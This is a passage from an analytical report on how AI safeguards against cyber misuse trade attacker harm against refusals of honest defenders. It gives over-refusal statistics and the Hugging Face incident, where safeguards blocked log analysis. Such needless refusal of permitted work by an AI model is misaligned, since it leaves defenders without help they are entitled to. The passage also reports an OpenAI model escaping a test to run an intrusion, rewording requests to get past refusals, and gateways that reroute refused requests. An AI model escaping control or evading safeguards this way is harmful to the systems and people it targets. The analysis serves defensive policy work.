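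The same reasoning applies to B, because a defender can also switch to another model. If an alternative halves both B and H, the threshold stays the same. The difference is mostly in timing, since an attacker can set up another model without time pressure, while a defender may discover the need for one in the middle of an intrusion. Alternatives therefore probably reduce H more than B in an emergency.

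### Why most refusals can hit honest users

Even an accurate model can refuse more honest people than attackers if attackers are rare. In Anthropic's Claude Code test, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of forbidden requests and 1.1% of permitted ones. If 1% of 100,000 requests were malicious, a model with those rates would refuse 843 of the 1,000 malicious requests and 1,089 of the 99,000 honest ones, so 56% of its refusals would go to honest users.

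| Malicious share of requests | Malicious requests refused | Honest requests refused | Honest share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 84 | 1,099 | 93% |
| 1% | 843 | 1,089 | 56% |
| 10% | 8,430 | 990 | 11% |

A model isn't necessarily too strict just because most of the users it refuses are honest. In the 1% case, the refusals do more good than harm overall as long as H is more than about 1.3 times B (1,089 ÷ 843).

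But the total can be positive even if the borderline refusals are mistakes. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, Haiku 5.5 has a d′ of 3.30 and a c of 0.64. Before accounting for how rare attackers are, a request exactly at its threshold is e^(3.30 × 0.64), or about 8.3, times as likely to come from the malicious group as from the honest one. With one attacker for every 99 honest users, the chance of malice at the threshold is 8.3 ÷ (8.3 + 99), or 7.7%. That threshold is right if H is about 12 times B. If H were only five times B, the model's refusals would still be worthwhile as a group, but it would be better for the model to answer the least suspicious of the requests it refuses.

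The test rates may not hold in real traffic. The permitted test requests are all sensitive security tasks, while most requests to AI models are not, so the refusal rate for honest users overall could be well below 1.1%. For a team pasting in live malware, it could be far higher. Real attackers disguise their requests, which would lower the 84.3% refusal rate for malicious requests, while the classifiers that the test left out would raise both rates. If the model refused 5% of honest requests, it would refuse 4,950 of them in the case where 1% of traffic is malicious, and 85% of its refusals would go to honest users. That 1% is an assumption, because providers don't publish the malicious share of their traffic.

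### Blocking benign requests on purpose

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block a band of requests that are probably benign. This safety margin appears to violate the rule, but Anthropic gives two reasons for it. Classifiers make mistakes, so the company allows only requests that look very clearly safe. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow, and a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only something in the margin, which is unlikely to be harmful. Anthropic counts the Amazon technique among these jailbreaks.

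Both reasons fit the rule if p is the true chance of malice, not how suspicious the request looks. Attackers try to make their requests look innocent. If they succeed, more than 1% of the requests that look 99% safe will come from attackers, so a careful provider will set its classifier to trigger earlier than appearances alone would warrant.

How often the safeguards trigger is less clear. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and it covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as cybersecurity. It is also an average across all users. If one session in 50 concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, those interruptions would add only two percentage points to the average. The safeguards could therefore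 block a security team in every session while rarely interrupting other users.

The launch figure also predates the classifier that Anthropic added before restoring access on 1 July. For Fable 5.1, released in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Nobody outside the company can work out how many remain without knowing how many there were per session before the change.

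A justified policy can still cause needless refusals. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A student whose harmless question about cells went to an older model got a needless refusal from Fable 5. But if Anthropic had waited, the student would still have had only the older model, and so would everyone with questions about other subjects. The same reasoning applies to a security analyst whose question went to Claude Opus 4.8.

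This justification weakens over time. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Once that classifier was ready, keeping the old one would have been hard to defend. For cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wider margin in Fable 5.1 because the new model is better at hacking, which raises H. Outsiders can't check whether the margin is wider than necessary without seeing how many attacks and honest requests fall inside it.

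The provider also sets the threshold, but the defender bears most of the harm from a needless refusal. The provider is also harmed if customers leave over refusals. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events.

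The company's staff wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which included large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, stayed inside the company.

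The disclosure doesn't name the models that refused, but TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. It also quotes a later post in which Hugging Face complained that the safeguards treated analyzing an exploit like launching one. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign and expects any blocks there to be false positives. If TechTarget is right, these refusals were errors by Anthropic's own standard.

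The refusals also look needless under the cost rule. An attacker already knows what they did, so reconstructing the timeline would add little to H, while B was large because the company was trying to contain a live intrusion. A log full of working exploits could help a different criminal, but that would be a reason to withhold the exploits and still provide the timeline.

The log itself may have triggered the blocks. Anthropic explains that the classifiers for its later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a fallback. That might also explain why Fable 5 refused so few runs when Kassianik and colleagues had it investigate contest logs, since an agent in that setup searches for a few entries at a time. Giving a model the same intrusion log with and without the exploit code could test this.

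One case shows that safeguards can obstruct a real investigation, but not how often they do. Teams whose models helped them have little reason to mention it in an incident report. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the number of blocked requests, their wording or the time lost before the switch. Bianco, writing for Cisco Talos, says the switch delayed the response, which is plausible, though the disclosure doesn't mention a delay.

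Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Later findings support this caveat. The intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test, and Bianco notes that OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's safeguards for that test. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the system-level safeguards it uses in production would have detected the attack. The incident is therefore evidence that safeguards can block defenders and, if OpenAI is right, can also catch attackers.

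### Critics and providers

Bianco objects to the safeguards because, he argues, every refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, while attackers can simply choose a model that doesn't refuse. He argues that accepting refusals made sense when the leading commercial models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. He advises organisations to measure how often models refuse and to have a fallback, such as a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a model the organisation controls. Running such a model takes scarce chips and specialised staff. He also suggests that companies in the same industry could share one.

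TechTarget describes an alliance of 15 security vendors, founded in July, whose proposed design would let a security centre switch to another AI model when a request fails. In a lab exercise at ExtraHop, which sells threat detection, many models refused to investigate attacks on a Windows vulnerability when the request named it. Most of them completed the investigation once staff described the attacks as odd network behaviour and set out the steps, though one major model refused every version. The goal had not changed, so many of the original refusals were probably needless. But the added steps may also have helped, and the article doesn't include how many times staff ran each version.

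These firms have something to sell, and they would have reason to use several models even if none ever refused. Palo Alto Networks found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests and that different models found different ones.

Refusals hinder at least some attackers. Anthropic's threat report covers people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. If free alternatives were just as good for every attack, those people would have had little reason to use a company's monitored service. Bianco says that state-backed groups that lost their accounts have moved to their own models, but attackers who have not moved still meet refusals.

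Providers don't deny that refusals hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates as AI companies try to keep malicious hackers from using the same abilities. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can steer the model. Anthropic therefore also offers Mythos 5 through products with a fixed purpose. One scans a customer's code and lists vulnerabilities with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask it for an exploit.

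Such a product keeps much of B and removes much of H. It suits predictable work like patching, but an analyst who finds an unfamiliar script on a web server needs to ask questions that no product designer anticipated, and so needs direct access to the model.

### Verified access

Providers can also reduce needless refusals by verifying who is asking. Suppose only one verified user in 10,000 is malicious. A request that attackers are 8.3 times as likely as other users to send would have a 0.08% chance of being malicious, compared with 7.7% if one user in 100 were malicious. Verification also lets the provider identify whom to cut off if something goes wrong. But it makes stolen accounts more valuable, so the programs require stronger sign-in security.

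| Program and level | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Permitted penetration tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Permitted attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
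| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Permitted penetration tests, writing exploits |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Two days is a long wait for someone whose server is under attack, so the program mainly helps people who apply before they need it.

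Neither company lets individuals apply for the levels that cover offensive work. A self-employed penetration tester with a registered firm may still qualify with Anthropic, for example by showing recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without such proof, a small firm needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration. People on Anthropic's free plan can't join. For individuals, OpenAI requires a paid plan, a physical security key and a minimum age of 18, which would exclude most players in a high-school contest.

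Security firms face another limit, because approval covers only work on their own systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work and doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. OpenAI bars firms from using Daybreak in anything customer-facing and refers those firms to a partner program.

Approval doesn't always loosen the safeguards on the newest models. Under Daybreak Blue, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards, so a defender at that level has to choose between OpenAI's latest models and fewer refusals. Even on models that support the looser setting, it is off by default.

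In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's program to banks' identity checks on customers. Banks look for activity that is unusual for a customer, and he objects that the program likewise rejects commands that stand out as potentially malicious. A penetration tester's ordinary commands stand out in this way, so checking identity helps only if the classifier then treats those commands as normal for that user.

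OpenAI has published one measurement of what verification changes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
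| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but this raised completions by only half a percentage point. Nearly all the remaining refusals must therefore come from the model's own training. Completions rose much more with the models that OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

This doesn't establish that verification lowers needless refusal in ordinary defensive work. The test doesn't cover tasks like malware analysis, which Blue is meant for. Some of the refused requests may also deserve refusal. One published example is a request for a complete program that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which is what a thief would want.

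The other evidence is weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol refused far less on Cybench after Kassianik and colleagues' account had passed OpenAI's first level of verification, but other things may also have changed between the two rounds of testing. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Claude Code refused to explain part of a malicious software package, then answered a similar question after the writer had been verified, but a model can change its answer on a second try even without verification.

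A proper test would send the same permitted defensive requests from verified and unverified accounts on the same day, several times each. It should also include requests that the verified level doesn't allow, to check that the system still refuses them from verified accounts.

### Measuring the operational cost

Bianco recommends tracking the refusal rate, which is a reasonable place to start but doesn't measure the harm refusals cause. After a refusal, one team may get an answer from another model in 30 seconds, while another team with the same refusal rate spends an hour reading code by hand.

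Time lost to a refusal is easy to define. It is the time a task takes from the first question to a working solution, by whatever route, minus the time the same task takes without the refusal. If the NCCDC students asked about 30 questions each and met the published 12.2% refusal rate, each had three or four refusals. At a hypothetical four minutes per refusal, a team of eight would lose about two hours of combined work. The average could still be misleading, because a delay does far more harm while the web server is down than in a quiet hour.

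The tester needs a list of tasks drawn up in advance to count the ones that never get finished, because a chat log can't show whether a student gave up or solved the problem elsewhere. With the list, the tester could also find tasks that people had stopped bringing to the model. Users who expect a refusal may avoid certain questions, which lowers the measured refusal rate without reducing the harm from refusals.

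Benchmarks can show how much refusals reduce a score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a score of 93.18%, but fell to 94th with 55.56% when its refusals counted as failures. The gap measures the most that refusals could harm a user who has no alternative.

The loss is smaller if an older model answers instead, but it is harder to measure. On another benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The difference of about five points may not be the effect of diversion, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. To measure that effect, the tester would have to run the diverted tasks on Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

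A defence competition could measure all of this at once. Organisers could randomly give some teams an assistant with standard safeguards and others the same assistant with verified access, then compare uptime, business tasks completed and points lost to the red team. One contest between ten teams of very different skill would provide only weak evidence. Organisers could strengthen it by repeating the experiment across regional contests and by having each team switch assistants halfway through, so that each team serves partly as its own comparison.

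The organisers could do the same with the red team's assistants. They would then know how many points the defenders lost because of refusals and how many points refusals stopped the attackers from taking. Dividing each total by the number of refused requests would give rough values for B and H in the same unit, which the rule for refusing requires. The value for H would be too low for the worst real cases, because the rules cap the points a red team can win for taking over a simulated water plant.
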